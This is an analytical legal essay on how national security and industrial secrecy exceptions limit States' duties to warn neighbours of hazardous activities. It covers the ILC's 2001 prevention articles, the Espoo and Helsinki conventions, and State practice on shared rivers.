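# Industrial secrecy and national security exceptions to duties to inform other States of hazardous activities

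## Duties to warn other States and the place of secrecy in them

Under international law, a State that hosts a dangerous activity, such as a chemical works, a dam or a nuclear plant, has a duty to warn the States that the activity could harm and to give them the technical information they need to judge the danger. Most instruments that contain this duty also let the host State withhold some information, usually to protect national security or industrial secrets. The two rules can conflict because the facts a neighbour most needs are sometimes the ones a government or company most wants to keep secret. The same problem has recently arisen with frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time), although lawyers have not settled whether duties written with factories and rivers in mind apply to AI.

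The usual model for these duties is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's jurists to codify and develop international law. The draft has nineteen short articles, each with an explanation of what the drafters meant.

The State of origin is the State in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. Control can be enough without lawful title, so a State that unlawfully occupies territory is responsible for the hazards there. The affected State, which the Commission calls the "State likely to be affected", need not have suffered any harm yet or share a border with the State of origin.

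### The duty to prevent harm

The duty to warn grew out of a State's older duty not to let its territory be used in ways that injure other States. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in the American state of Washington caused by fumes from a Canadian smelter. In 1949 the International Court of Justice decided the Corfu Channel case, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held that a State must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States, and it based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity".

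The central obligation in the 2001 articles is to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at any event to minimise the risk of it. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It concerns conduct, so a State that did everything it reasonably could has complied even if harm occurs. The International Law Commission describes the standard as the care expected of a good government, and more hazardous activities require more care. A State must also keep up with technical change, since precautions that were reasonable when a plant opened may no longer be reasonable twenty years later.

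Two thresholds limit the duty to warn of cross-border harm. First, the harm must be "significant", which the Commission defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. Second, there must be sufficient risk, judged by the probability and size of the harm together, so a high chance of significant harm qualifies, as does a low chance of disaster. The test of risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so an operator's sincere underestimate of the danger does not exempt the activity.

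### From assessment to emergency

The procedural duties follow the stages of a project. Under article 6, nobody may start a hazardous activity without the State's permission, and under article 7, the State must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The company that wants the permit normally carries out the assessment, following official guidelines. The Commission presumes that the State will name an authority to evaluate the assessment and will accept responsibility for the conclusions. Domestic law largely determines what else the assessment must contain.

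If the assessment points to a risk of significant transboundary harm, article 8 requires the State of origin to send the affected State a timely warning, the assessment, and the available technical and other relevant information on which the assessment is based. The Commission takes this information to include both raw data and the analysis from which the State of origin drew its conclusion about the risk. The State of origin must then wait up to six months for the affected State's response before deciding on the permit.

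Either side may ask for consultations under article 9, and both must conduct them in good faith and with the aim of finding a solution. The affected State has no veto. If the talks fail, the State of origin may go ahead, provided it takes the other's interests into account. Information therefore matters a good deal to the affected State, which can only argue for safeguards or prepare its own defences and needs facts to do either.

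The duty to inform continues after the activity begins. Article 12 obliges both sides to exchange, in a timely manner, all available information relevant to prevention while the activity runs. The exchange may have to continue after closure, as with a nuclear site that leaves waste behind. Article 13 adds a duty to inform the people who may be harmed and to find out their views. If an emergency occurs, article 17 requires the State of origin to notify the affected State without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to supply all relevant and available information.

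### What binds whom

These provisions do not bind States merely because the Commission drafted them. The Commission wrote them as a framework convention and recommended that the General Assembly adopt it. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the lawyer who steered the drafting from 1997, records that the Assembly only took note of the text. The International Law Commission's index page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on the articles. By the time of the General Assembly's resolution *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the subject had been on and off the agenda for two decades.

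Parts of the articles nevertheless overlap with customary law, the unwritten law that arises when States follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. The strongest recent authority is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025. The Court held that the duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to co-operate in protecting it are both customary. It counted risk assessment, and notifying and consulting other States "as appropriate", among the elements of due diligence. It also quoted the Commission's commentary on the degree of care that a well-resourced State owes. The opinion is not binding, but a government would now struggle to argue that it never owes its neighbours a warning. The articles' detailed procedures, particularly the six-month wait, are harder to present as custom. The Court was discussing environmental harm,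 whereas the 2001 articles also cover harm to persons and property.

Treaties give these duties a firmer legal basis for the States that join them. The best known is the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, signed at Espoo in Finland in 1991 and in force since 1997, which obliges its parties to assess major projects, notify one another and consult. Its secrecy clause is article 2(8). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* lists 44 States and the European Union as parties. The United States, Russia and Iceland signed but never ratified, and China does not appear on the list. According to the University of Bergen's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, a 2001 amendment opened the treaty to UN members outside the region of the UN's Economic Commission for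 Europe, but every party on the Dutch list except Canada is in Europe, the Caucasus or Central Asia.

### Who holds the facts, and who may see them

The operator is the first to have information about a hazard. The State of origin gets it through permits, assessments and inspections, and the affected State gets it last, if at all. The International Law Commission assumes that the State of origin will normally obtain information useful for prevention. The affected State may know better which of its towns or wetlands are vulnerable, but it cannot inspect a plant abroad or compel a foreign company to answer its questions.

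The State of origin may also know little about the danger. Pemmaraju recounts that during the drafting, developing countries had in mind the Bhopal disaster, the 1984 gas leak in India at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. They objected to answering for risks that only a foreign multinational understood. A 1989 proposal would have bound a State only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the danger. A later version presumed such knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy them. Under the 2001 commentary, the obligations apply to a State that knew or should have known of the danger, and the State has a continuing duty to find out which activities are risky.

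Article 8 covers both private and public projects, but it requires States to share only "available" information, which the Commission explains as information developed in relation to the activity. A regulator that never asks a company for its data therefore has little to share and no need to invoke secrecy. Due diligence puts some limit on this ignorance, but how much information a State must demand from a company will depend on the hazard.

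States have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. An industrial secret is commercially valuable information that its holder keeps confidential, such as a recipe or a process; most national laws call it a trade secret. A company that gives one to a regulator wants assurance that it will not reach a competitor across the border. Classified information is information to which a government has formally restricted access because it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Domestic law defines both categories, so the State of origin largely decides what falls into them. However, placing information in either category does not settle whether a State may withhold it under international law. Article 14, the secrecy exception in the Commission's text, protects information "vital" to national security, and governments classify a great deal that is not vital. The article also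 does not allow a State to withhold information simply to avoid objections or embarrassment.

Who would receive the information also matters. Articles 8 and 12 concern disclosure to another government, which can take place in confidence through diplomatic channels. Article 13 concerns disclosure to the public, and the International Law Commission accepts that confidentiality may limit public participation. Publication destroys an industrial secret, while a confidential briefing to a few foreign officials may preserve it if they can be trusted not to pass it to their own industry. With military information, disclosure to the neighbouring government may be the greater concern, because that government can be the one from which the State of origin wants to hide it. Information given to a government may also have to be shared with the public. After receiving a notification, the affected State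 is supposed to inform those of its people who are at risk, so a State of origin that wants confidentiality has to agree in advance on what may be passed on.

### One factory, three ways of not telling

Suppose State A plans to license a factory on a river a few kilometres upstream of its border with State B, where towns get their drinking water from the river. The factory will make a solvent, using a catalyst whose recipe the company keeps secret. In a separate hall, it will make rocket propellant for A's army. B might end up without information in three legally distinct ways, with or without a legal ground.

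A has no duty to inform B about matters the articles do not cover. B's solvent makers may fear that cheap competition will ruin them, but the articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, a wording the International Law Commission chose to exclude harm from economic and monetary policy. A's plans for using its rockets also fall outside the articles. The Commission gives the example of a stockpile of weapons, where the articles address the risk that the stockpile will explode but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in war. A definition that keeps information or an activity outside the duty in this way is a scope limit, and where one applies, A does not need an excuse for withholding information.

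Treaties draw such limits in other ways. The University of Oregon's copy of the *Convention On Environmental Impact Assessment In A Transboundary Context* (Espoo) defines a "proposed activity" as one subject to a decision of a competent authority. Espoo also lists the activities it covers, and when the United Kingdom signed in 1991 it complained that the list included offshore oil and gas production but left out production on land. The Commission decided against a list of its own, partly because new technology would soon make it outdated. A State can also narrow a treaty's scope for itself alone. Canada ratified Espoo with a reservation for projects outside federal jurisdiction over environmental assessment. The Dutch Treaty Database records objections from eight States, several of which could not tell how much of the treaty Canada had accepted.

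A secrecy exception works differently, because it presupposes that A owes the information. A notifies B of the factory, describes what a spill would do to the river and how far an explosion might reach, and withholds the recipe and the tonnage of propellant. B then knows that A has withheld information and can dispute how much. A must still share as much as it can. The recipe is probably easier to withhold, since B can prepare for a solvent spill without knowing how the catalyst works, unless the catalyst itself is toxic and could reach the water. The tonnage is harder to withhold because it is military information that also determines the size of the blast, so an engineer in B could work it out from the danger zone.

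A may also license the factory without telling B anything, and without claiming that the rules do not apply or that secrecy excuses its silence. This may be lawful, since A may have assessed the project in good faith and found no significant risk abroad. But if the assessment did reveal such a risk, A has broken article 8, and it has not used an exception because it never invoked one.

If A does not notify B of an activity, B cannot tell why. The Commission's remedy is Article 11, which lets B send A a documented request for notification if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious risk. If A still believes that it owes no notification, it must give documented reasons. B can then insist on consultations, during which A may have to reduce the risk or suspend the work for a time. A must therefore take a position that B can contest. But B must justify its request first, although it has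 less information, and the Commission expects more than a vague apprehension.

If the two States cannot agree on the facts or on a way to settle the dispute within six months, either may demand an impartial fact-finding commission, whose report both must consider in good faith but need not accept. Courts have not imposed heavy consequences for failing to inform either. In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Uruguay had authorised mills on a shared river without first informing Argentina, as a bilateral treaty required. Pemmaraju relates that the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive ones, and held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy.

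## Article 14 of the International Law Commission's prevention articles

Article 14 permits the State of origin to withhold data and information vital to its "national security" or to "the protection of industrial secrets", or "concerning intellectual property". The State must still "cooperate in good faith" with the affected State in providing "as much information as possible under the circumstances".

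The International Law Commission (2001) intended the exception to be narrow but defined none of its key terms. Since the articles never became a treaty, no tribunal has had to apply the exception as treaty law. Interpreters must therefore rely on its wording, a page of commentary and the drafting history, which are not always consistent.

### What the State may withhold

The word "vital" in Article 14 excludes information that is merely sensitive. The article also lacks a phrase such as "which it considers", which treaties use to make a clause self-judging, meaning that the State relying on the clause decides whether its conditions are met. The affected State can therefore argue that a particular item is not vital. A court with jurisdiction could examine the point, although courts tend to be cautious when a government invokes national security.

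The articles do not define national security, but they protect only the security of the State of origin. If State A hosts an ally's missiles, Article 14 does not cover information that matters only to the ally's security, though A could usually argue that betraying an ally would damage its own security too. Military activities as such are not exempt. The International Law Commission (2000) recorded Pemmaraju's view that the articles would cover military activities if they caused transboundary harm and were otherwise lawful. A government that stores explosives at a base near the border must therefore assess the danger and notify its neighbour, as it would for a private factory, though Article 14 may allow it to leave some information out of the notification.

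The International Law Commission thought it highly probable that some hazardous activities would use sophisticated technology that domestic law already protects. Leaving the definition of an industrial secret to domestic law, however, lets a State enlarge the category by amending its trade secret law. It also means that a recipe may be protected in one State but not in its neighbour.

The word "vital" should narrow the exception. On a natural reading it governs industrial secrets as well as national security, so the State may withhold only what it must withhold to keep the secret. A solvent's toxicity would rarely pass that test, because it reveals little about how the solvent is made. The French version of the 1994 draft supports this reading, because the International Law Commission used one adjective, "vitales", for both grounds. In its 2001 commentary, the Commission uses looser language,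 referring to information that "is considered an industrial secret" without addressing whether withholding it is vital.

The words "concerning intellectual property" are broader still. Grammatically they are an alternative to "vital", so a State could withhold information merely because it concerns intellectual property. That literal reading would be absurd, because an environmental impact assessment is itself a copyright work, and copyright can hardly entitle a government to keep a safety report from the people it concerns. Patents are an even odder reason for secrecy, since an inventor normally has to publish an invention to patent it.

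Until 2000 the draft covered only national security and industrial secrets. France then objected, in comments to the International Law Commission, that "industrial secrets" was too restrictive. It proposed to cover information vital to national security or "protected by intellectual property rights". Pemmaraju's revised draft kept industrial secrets and added "or concerning intellectual property", a change that the Commission noted in a single sentence of its report on that session. France's wording would have required a legal right over the information, whereas the adopted wording requires only some connection with such a right.

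In its commentary, the International Law Commission returned to something close to the French formula and described the third ground as information protected by intellectual property rights, which is the more sensible reading. But no reading makes sense of every word. The Commission also remarked that industrial secrets are themselves part of intellectual property, and that it used both terms to give sufficient coverage. If so, a government could always withhold an industrial secret on the intellectual property ground and never have to show that withholding was vital. Confining "intellectual property" to rights other than secrets would avoid this, but most of those rights protect things that are already public, so the ground would cover little beyond unpublished drawings, software and the like.

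The phrase "may be withheld" permits secrecy but does not require it. Article 14 therefore allows a State of origin to show its neighbour a classified safety study, although the State's domestic law may forbid this. Some earlier texts made the duty to share information depend on domestic law. *Ninth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (Barboza, 1993), by the Argentine lawyer who led the project before Pemmaraju, quotes one of them, the UN Environment Programme's 1987 principles on impact assessment. Under those principles, a State should pass on relevant information unless its national laws prohibit it, so a parliament could abolish the duty by passing a secrecy act. Article 14 does not mention national law, and a State that relies on it to withhold security information has to show that the information is vital, whatever its statutes provide.

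Article 14 allows States, not companies, to withhold information. A firm cannot cite it to refuse data to its own regulator, because the article concerns only what one State tells another. In its comments to the International Law Commission in 2000, the Netherlands argued that private companies should have obligations as well as the some protection they gained from the clause on industrial secrets. It said States should pass laws requiring companies to keep them informed of hazardous activities at all times. The final articles contain no such express provision.

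### What the State must still share

A State that validly withholds information must still cooperate in good faith with the affected State to provide "as much information as possible". The International Law Commission's examples of such information include a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm to which the other State may be exposed. For a chemical plant, the affected State should at least learn that a leak could reach it, what the gas would do to people and how far it might travel, even if it does not learn how the plant works.

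These are only examples, so a State that supplies a general description has not necessarily done enough. If it could also disclose the quantity of gas without giving away the secret, it should. According to the International Law Commission, "under the circumstances" refers to "the conditions invoked for withholding the information". This ties the amount withheld to the reason given, so a State cannot use a claim about a secret catalyst to justify withholding information about the storage tanks. It also presupposes that the State has given a reason. The article contains no express duty to tell the neighbour that something is missing, but a State that removes pages from an assessment without saying so has invoked no reason for withholding them, and it would have trouble presenting this as cooperation in good faith.

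The examples do not settle whether a State must disclose the extent of possible harm when doing so would reveal a secret, as when a blast radius reveals how much propellant an army has stored. The State probably must disclose the radius anyway, since the Commission expressly listed the extent of harm among the information to be shared. A government could reply that the list applies only as far as the circumstances permit. It might then deliberately overstate the danger zone, which would protect the population without revealing the true tonnage, but would also make the activity look more dangerous than it is.

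Good faith imposes some requirements of its own. In its commentary on consultations under article 9, the International Law Commission quotes the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, which held that negotiations are not meaningful when a party insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". Applied to secrecy, this would rule out a blanket refusal by a State that never considered providing a summary, a redacted copy or a confidential briefing. But the Commission concedes that article 14 essentially relies on the parties' good faith, and an affected State that has not seen the withheld material cannot easily judge how much more the other State could have disclosed.

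The exception in article 14 also covers information owed to the public under article 13. A State of origin that withholds such information on grounds of secrecy must still cooperate with the affected State, but article 14 imposes no direct duty towards the people living near the border. In practice, they would hear from their own government, if it was free to tell them.

### Duties that the exception does not reach

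The International Law Commission's commentary lists article 14 as an exception to the duties in article 8 on notification, article 12 on the exchange of information during the activity, and article 13 on informing the public. The text of article 14 does not identify these duties, and the commentary's list omits several others.

The most important provision is article 7, which requires a State to assess possible harm abroad even when the activity is secret. A defence ministry may have to use its own cleared experts and keep the full report confidential, but it must still work out what an accident would do across the border. The assessment is necessary because a State that has not studied the danger cannot describe it in general terms or supply anything else under the second half of article 14.

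According to the International Law Commission, one of its members pointed out a weakness in this arrangement in 2000. The member warned that a State of origin might be inclined not to assess risks very thoroughly, since finding a significant risk would bring further obligations, beginning with notification. The incentive is stronger for secret projects, because their officials have an additional reason to prefer a reassuring answer and fewer outsiders will read their assessments. A superficial assessment may do more than article 14 could to keep a neighbouring State uninformed, without the State of origin having to mention secrecy.

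The commentary's list also omits article 17, on emergency notification. This reasonably suggests, but does not establish, that a State may not withhold information such as the composition of an approaching toxic cloud. Article 14 is worded generally, and the commentary is only an aid to reading it. The list may also reflect an older structure of the draft, because Pemmaraju added the emergency article in 2000, when the secrecy clause was already years old. However, the International Law Commission reports that it adopted the commentaries between 30 July and 3 August 2001, by which time article 17 was in the text and the list used the final numbering. In practice, governments' record of sharing information about nuclear accidents is mixed.

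The list also omits consultations under article 9 and the reply that a State of origin owes under article 11 when a neighbour asks why it received no notification. A State may withhold its secrets during consultations, but it may not refuse to consult because the subject is secret.

### How the wording changed

The clause derives from earlier rules on shared rivers and other natural resources. In 1978 an expert group of the UN Environment Programme produced draft principles on such resources, one of which dealt with information that national legislation or international conventions prevented a State from transmitting. In 1988 the International Law Commission included a security exception in its draft articles on international watercourses. This was draft article 20, "Data and information vital to national defence or security", which came at the end of a group of provisions on planned measures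 such as dams.

Barboza based his own clause on the Commission's draft watercourse clause and extended it to cover industrial secrets. The Commission had described the watercourse clause as a balance between one State's need for confidentiality and another's need to know about possible adverse effects. Barboza drew from this the principle that the affected State should not be left entirely without information. The balance changed over successive versions of the clause.

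| Version | Grounds for withholding | Remaining duty |
|---|---|---|
| UN Environment Programme principles, 1978 | Obstacles in national legislation or international conventions | Cooperate to find "a satisfactory solution" |
| Barboza's draft, 1993 | Information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets | Provide "any information that it is able to provide" |
| Commission's provisional text, 1994 | As in 1993 | Provide "as much information as can be provided" |
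| Pemmaraju's revised draft, 2000 | Adds "or concerning intellectual property" | As in 1994 |
| Article 14, 2001 | As in 2000 | Provide "as much information as possible" |

Barboza's version of the remaining duty was weak. A government whose own secrecy law forbade disclosure could say that it was not "able" to provide anything, so domestic law could still excuse it from the duty. His phrase also didn't specify how much information a State had to provide, so a token disclosure might have satisfied it.

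The Commission debated the draft in May and June 1993. The International Law Commission (1993) recorded support for such a clause, which some members considered necessary if States were to supply information to one another at all. But members also feared that States would use it to evade the whole system of prevention. They suggested defining "national security" and "industrial secrets" narrowly and strengthening the second half of the draft. Another proposal was to add "and in a spirit of good-neighbourliness", a phrase from the 1978 principles, after "in good faith".

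A more fundamental objection was that the exception increased inequality between States and might defeat the duty to cooperate in good faith. The State of origin could decide which information to transmit, and even whether to transmit any. According to the International Law Commission, the objection also applied to the affected State's right to open consultations on its own initiative. A State that knew nothing might no longer be inclined to use that right, and under Barboza's draft it had to support its request with a technical explanation.

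The drafters acted on part of this criticism. The International Law Commission (1994) provisionally adopted a text that required as much information as the State could provide, which at least made maximum effort the standard. The UN Secretariat's *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2001) records a stronger proposal, made in the General Assembly's legal committee in late 2000, to require "all data and information to the extent that circumstances permit". This would have made full disclosure the starting point and required a reason for each omission. The Commission did not adopt it, but its final phrase, "as much information as possible", is firmer than the 1994 wording because it depends less obviously on what the withholding State feels able to do.

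Article 2, which explains the terms used in the articles, defines neither national security nor industrial secrets. The final text also omits the reference to good-neighbourliness. The addition of intellectual property in 2000 broadened the exception, although narrower terms had been requested in 1993. The final article thus places a stronger duty on States that withhold information than Barboza proposed, but also gives them broader grounds for withholding it.

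It is less clear that the Commission answered the objection about discretion over whether to transmit anything. Article 14 permits a State to withhold "data and information", and article 8 treats notification of the risk as separate from the technical information that accompanies it. This suggests that a State can withhold some technical information but must still send the warning. That is hard to apply to an installation whose existence is secret, such as an undeclared weapons laboratory, because any warning would reveal that it exists. The examples in the commentary point towards a compromise, in which the State describes the type and reach of the possible harm without identifying the installation. A government running a secret laboratory may well decide to send nothing, which leaves the question of what its neighbour can do.

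### Checks on a claim of secrecy

If the affected State receives an incomplete notification, its first recourse is to request consultations under article 9. The International Law Commission accepts that a State may request them simply to clear up ambiguities in a notification or in later exchanges of information. This low threshold allows the affected State to ask what is missing, on which ground it was withheld, and whether a summary would suffice.

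If no notification came, the affected State can request one under article 11, and a State of origin that refuses must give it a documented explanation. The International Law Commission requires "the same kind of justification" for the refusal as for the request. A bare claim of secrecy would not meet that standard, because the explanation has to show why the State has no duty to notify, for instance that its assessment found no significant risk. The State of origin could still leave sensitive details out of the explanation, and a neighbour with few facts of its own would find the explanation hard to refute.

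Article 11 became less favourable to the affected State in one respect. Barboza proposed that if the activity turned out to be hazardous, the State of origin should pay for the neighbour's study of it. By 1994 the International Law Commission had reduced this to an equitable share of the cost, and the final article contains no rule on costs. A poor State that suspects a secret plant across the border must therefore finance its own investigation. France considered the procedure too harsh on the State of origin. In its comments, it asked the Commission to delete the paragraph on interim measures, including suspension of the activity, because the paragraph created "a sort of presumption of bad faith". The Commission kept the provision but replaced the fixed six-month suspension with a reasonable period.

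The last check is the fact-finding commission under article 19, which can deal with any dispute about the interpretation or application of the articles, including article 14. Each side nominates a member, and those members choose a chairperson of another nationality. A State cannot block the process by refusing to take part, because if it nominates nobody within three months, the other side may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single person to act as the whole commission. The International Law Commission notes that such bodies can usually hold hearings and examine witnesses, and it considers that disputes between States often arise from a poor grasp of the facts.

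In a dispute about secret information, a neutral expert could examine the withheld material and report on the danger without revealing the details. But article 19 does not expressly oblige the State of origin to give fact-finders access to its documents or facilities. Article 33 of the UN's 1997 Watercourses Convention, by contrast, requires the parties to give a fact-finding commission the information it needs and let it inspect relevant facilities. In 2000 the Netherlands urged the International Law Commission to use article 33 as a model because it gave fact-finders far wider powers. The UN Secretariat recorded a similar suggestion from the Sixth Committee that year that fact-finders should also be able to conciliate. Other governments wanted weaker provisions, and Turkey opposed any compulsory procedure. The Commission settled for a compulsory inquiry without a binding result, so a government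 can go through the inquiry and still keep its information secret.

### The parent clause and river-flow data

There is little recorded practice under article 14, and the closest substitute is the clause it was based on, article 20 of the 1988 draft on watercourses. That clause became article 31 of the UN's 1997 Watercourses Convention, which has been in force since 2014. Article 31 provides that "nothing in the present Convention" obliges a State to provide data or information "vital to its national defence or security", and adds the same duty to cooperate in good faith. Because the exception applies to the whole Convention, it also limits what a State must show to the fact-finders under article 33.

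Article 31 has no exception for industrial secrets. The Commission reused its security formula in 2008, in article 19 of its draft articles on transboundary aquifers, and again left out industrial secrets, although its 2001 articles had a clause covering them. Presumably it considered commercial secrecy less important for water than for factories.

River-flow figures are a good test of such a clause. The Convention requires States to regularly exchange readily available data on the condition of a watercourse, and downstream States use flow data to predict floods and plan irrigation. Upstream governments sometimes treat the same figures as strategic because they reveal how dams operate and can strengthen a neighbour's claim to more water. Only some of these concerns relate to defence or security in the ordinary sense. The practice of India and China is instructive, but neither could rely on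 article 31 as a treaty right because neither has joined the Convention. China voted against it in 1997 and India abstained.

India classifies flow data for the Indus, Ganges and Brahmaputra basins, which extend into neighbouring countries, while data on most rivers that stay within India are open. Researchers need official permission to use the classified data and must agree to keep them confidential. Yet India has shared such data with other governments by agreement. Under the 1996 Ganges treaty, Indian and Bangladeshi teams jointly record the daily flow at Farakka, near the border, and the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty provides for a regular exchange of daily figures with Pakistan. The fact that a State classifies data is therefore poor evidence that disclosing them to a neighbour would harm a vital interest.

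In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India declared that it was holding the Indus treaty in abeyance until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied giving such support. When floods threatened that August, India sent warnings through its high commission in Islamabad instead of the commission the treaty had set up. India's position was that the treaty's duties were suspended, not that the data were too sensitive to share. This left India free to decide what to send and to present the warnings as a humanitarian gesture.

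China shared data with India on the Brahmaputra, which rises in Tibet, under memoranda that covered only the flood season. In 2017, during a military stand-off between the two countries at Doklam, India did not receive the season's data. China's foreign ministry said it was upgrading a measuring station after flood damage, but Bangladeshi officials told the BBC that their country was still getting data from China, which made the explanation hard to accept in full. Exchanges with India resumed in 2018, but the memorandum on the Brahmaputra lapsed in 2023. In August 2025, a month after it began building a very large hydropower project on the river's lower course in Tibet, China agreed to give India hydrological information in emergencies, on humanitarian grounds. That is much less than the regular exchange the Convention would require.

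China has gradually shared more data on the Mekong. From 2002 it gave the Mekong River Commission, whose members are Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam, flood-season data from two stations on the upper river, and in 2020 it agreed to supply data from those stations all year. The arrangement covered water levels and rainfall but not the operating plans of China's dams, which downstream fishermen and farmers most need when levels change suddenly. In January 2021 the river had been falling for several days before China told its neighbours that it was cutting the outflow from the Jinghong dam for work on the power grid. Since 2020 the Mekong Dam Monitor, an American project, has published estimates of reservoir levels from satellite images. It is harder to claim that a figure is vital to national security when anyone can make a fair estimate of it from such images.

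None of these governments publicly cited article 31 to justify withholding data, and there appears to be no public record of any State invoking article 14 by name against a neighbour. This is not very surprising, because a State that invokes either clause concedes that it owes the information in principle and must provide as much as possible. It keeps more freedom by limiting the agreement to a few months of the year, blaming a damaged station or suspending the treaty.

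## The Espoo Convention's secrecy clause and its European relatives

Article 14 never became treaty law, but the Espoo Convention's secrecy clause, article 2(8), binds its parties, and governments have expressly relied on it. The clause is looser than article 14, and some of those who cite it read into it terms that it does not contain, whether in favour of the State of origin or against it.

### What article 2(8) protects

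Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention, in the UN's 2017 edition, preserves the parties' right to apply national laws, regulations, administrative provisions or "accepted legal practices" that protect information whose supply would be "prejudicial to industrial and commercial secrecy or national security". A government that relies on the clause therefore needs both a national rule or practice that protects the information and some harm that would follow from supplying it. An official cannot refuse arbitrarily, though a settled practice of the defence ministry might be enough if the legal system accepts it.

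"Prejudicial" is a lower threshold than "vital". Commercial information meets it almost automatically, because the clause requires only harm to secrecy, and disclosing a secret always harms its secrecy. The company need not show that it would lose customers or money. For military information, disclosure would have to harm national security, so classification alone meets only half of the test. The clause does not make the State the sole judge of prejudice, but most of the evidence will come from the State's own law and officials.

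If one member State of the European Union sends a file to another, the secrecy rules of the State where the developer proposes to build apply under article 10 of the Union's directive on environmental impact assessment.

Two other European treaties use a similar formula. States adopted both at Helsinki on 17 March 1992, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also sponsored the Espoo Convention. UNECE's *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* (2013) covers accidents involving dangerous substances, and its *Convention on the Protection and Use of Transboundary Watercourses and International Lakes* covers shared rivers, lakes and groundwater.

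| Clause | Threshold | Whose law decides | Express remaining duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Law Commission, article 14 | "Vital" to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or "concerning" intellectual property | No reference to national law in the text, though national law normally defines industrial secrets | Provide "as much information as possible" |
| Espoo Convention, article 2(8) | Supply would be "prejudicial" | National law or accepted legal practice | None |
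| Industrial Accidents Convention, article 22 | Information "related to" secrecy or security | National law or accepted legal practice, and applicable international regulations | None, but a recipient must respect confidentiality |
| Helsinki Water Convention, article 8 | Information "related to" secrecy or security | National legal systems and applicable supranational regulations | None |

The two Helsinki clauses are the loosest, because they apply even if disclosure would cause no harm. They fit awkwardly with the duties around them. Article 6 of the Water Convention calls for "the widest exchange of information, as early as possible", but Article 8 lets the parties keep all their secrecy laws. Chad and Senegal joined the Water Convention in 2018, after its parties had opened it to States outside the UNECE region, so its secrecy clause is no longer purely European. Article 31 of the UN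 Watercourses Convention has a narrower exception, which does not cover commercial secrets.

Article 22 of the Industrial Accidents Convention usefully adds that if a State chooses to share protected information, the recipient must keep it confidential, respect the conditions attached, and use it only for the purpose for which it was supplied. This addresses a real concern that neighbours might pass trade secrets to their own industry. However, the article does not require States to share protected information, and its exception covers the whole Convention, including the duty to notify neighbours of an accident without delay.

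The Industrial Accidents Convention also relies heavily on scope limits. It does not apply to nuclear accidents or to accidents at military installations, and it covers an activity only if the quantity of a dangerous substance reaches a listed threshold. The threshold is 0.15 metric tons for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, and 25 metric tons for chlorine. A State that stores chlorine at a military base near the border has no obligations to its neighbour under the Convention regarding that chlorine, whatever the quantity, and does not need article 22 to withhold information about it.

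### Whether Espoo requires the State to share the rest

Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention and article 8 of the Water Convention protect commercial secrets in a similar way to article 14, but neither requires a State that keeps a secret to share whatever else it can. The International Law Commission cited both as "similar protection", which may have encouraged the assumption that Espoo includes this duty.

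This does not mean that one secret page justifies withholding the whole file. Article 2(8) covers only information whose supply would be prejudicial, and the ordinary rules still apply to the remainder. Those rules are fairly demanding. A notification must include any available information on the possible impact across the border. Appendix II then sets minimum contents for the assessment file, including:

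- a description of the activity, its purpose and its likely impact, with an estimate of how significant that impact is
- the measures that would reduce the impact
- the predictive methods, "underlying assumptions" and environmental data used
- gaps in knowledge and uncertainties
- a summary for non-specialists

The State of origin must send this file to the affected State, and both States must arrange for people in the threatened area to see it and comment.

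Appendix II does not fill the gap completely, because the appendices are part of the Convention and article 2(8) qualifies them too. For the rocket propellant factory near the border, the tonnage of propellant is one of the assumptions behind any calculation of the blast. If supplying the figure would harm A's security, A may leave it out, and Appendix II does not expressly require A to offer a substitute, such as a range or an upper limit. The appendix's item on gaps in knowledge is of little help, since A knows the tonnage. Article 14 probably would require a substitute.

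Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires States to perform every treaty in good faith, even if the treaty does not say so. A government that classified an assessment simply to avoid objections would therefore be misusing article 2(8). A total refusal would also defeat the purpose of the consultations required by article 5, since the two sides could not discuss how to reduce an impact that one of them refused to describe. But the International Court of Justice held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. Good faith is therefore a weak basis for demanding a specially written summary of a genuine secret, though it is a sound basis for challenging secrecy used as a pretext.

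The affected State has a better argument under article 2(10), which preserves the parties' other obligations under international law concerning activities with effects across borders. Article 2(8) prevents Espoo from overriding national secrecy laws, but it does not authorise a State to breach a duty from another source. If customary law requires a warning, as the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change suggests, a State cannot rely on article 2(8) to withhold it. But custom is vague about detail, so this argument would probably secure the warning and an outline of the danger and leave the rest in dispute.

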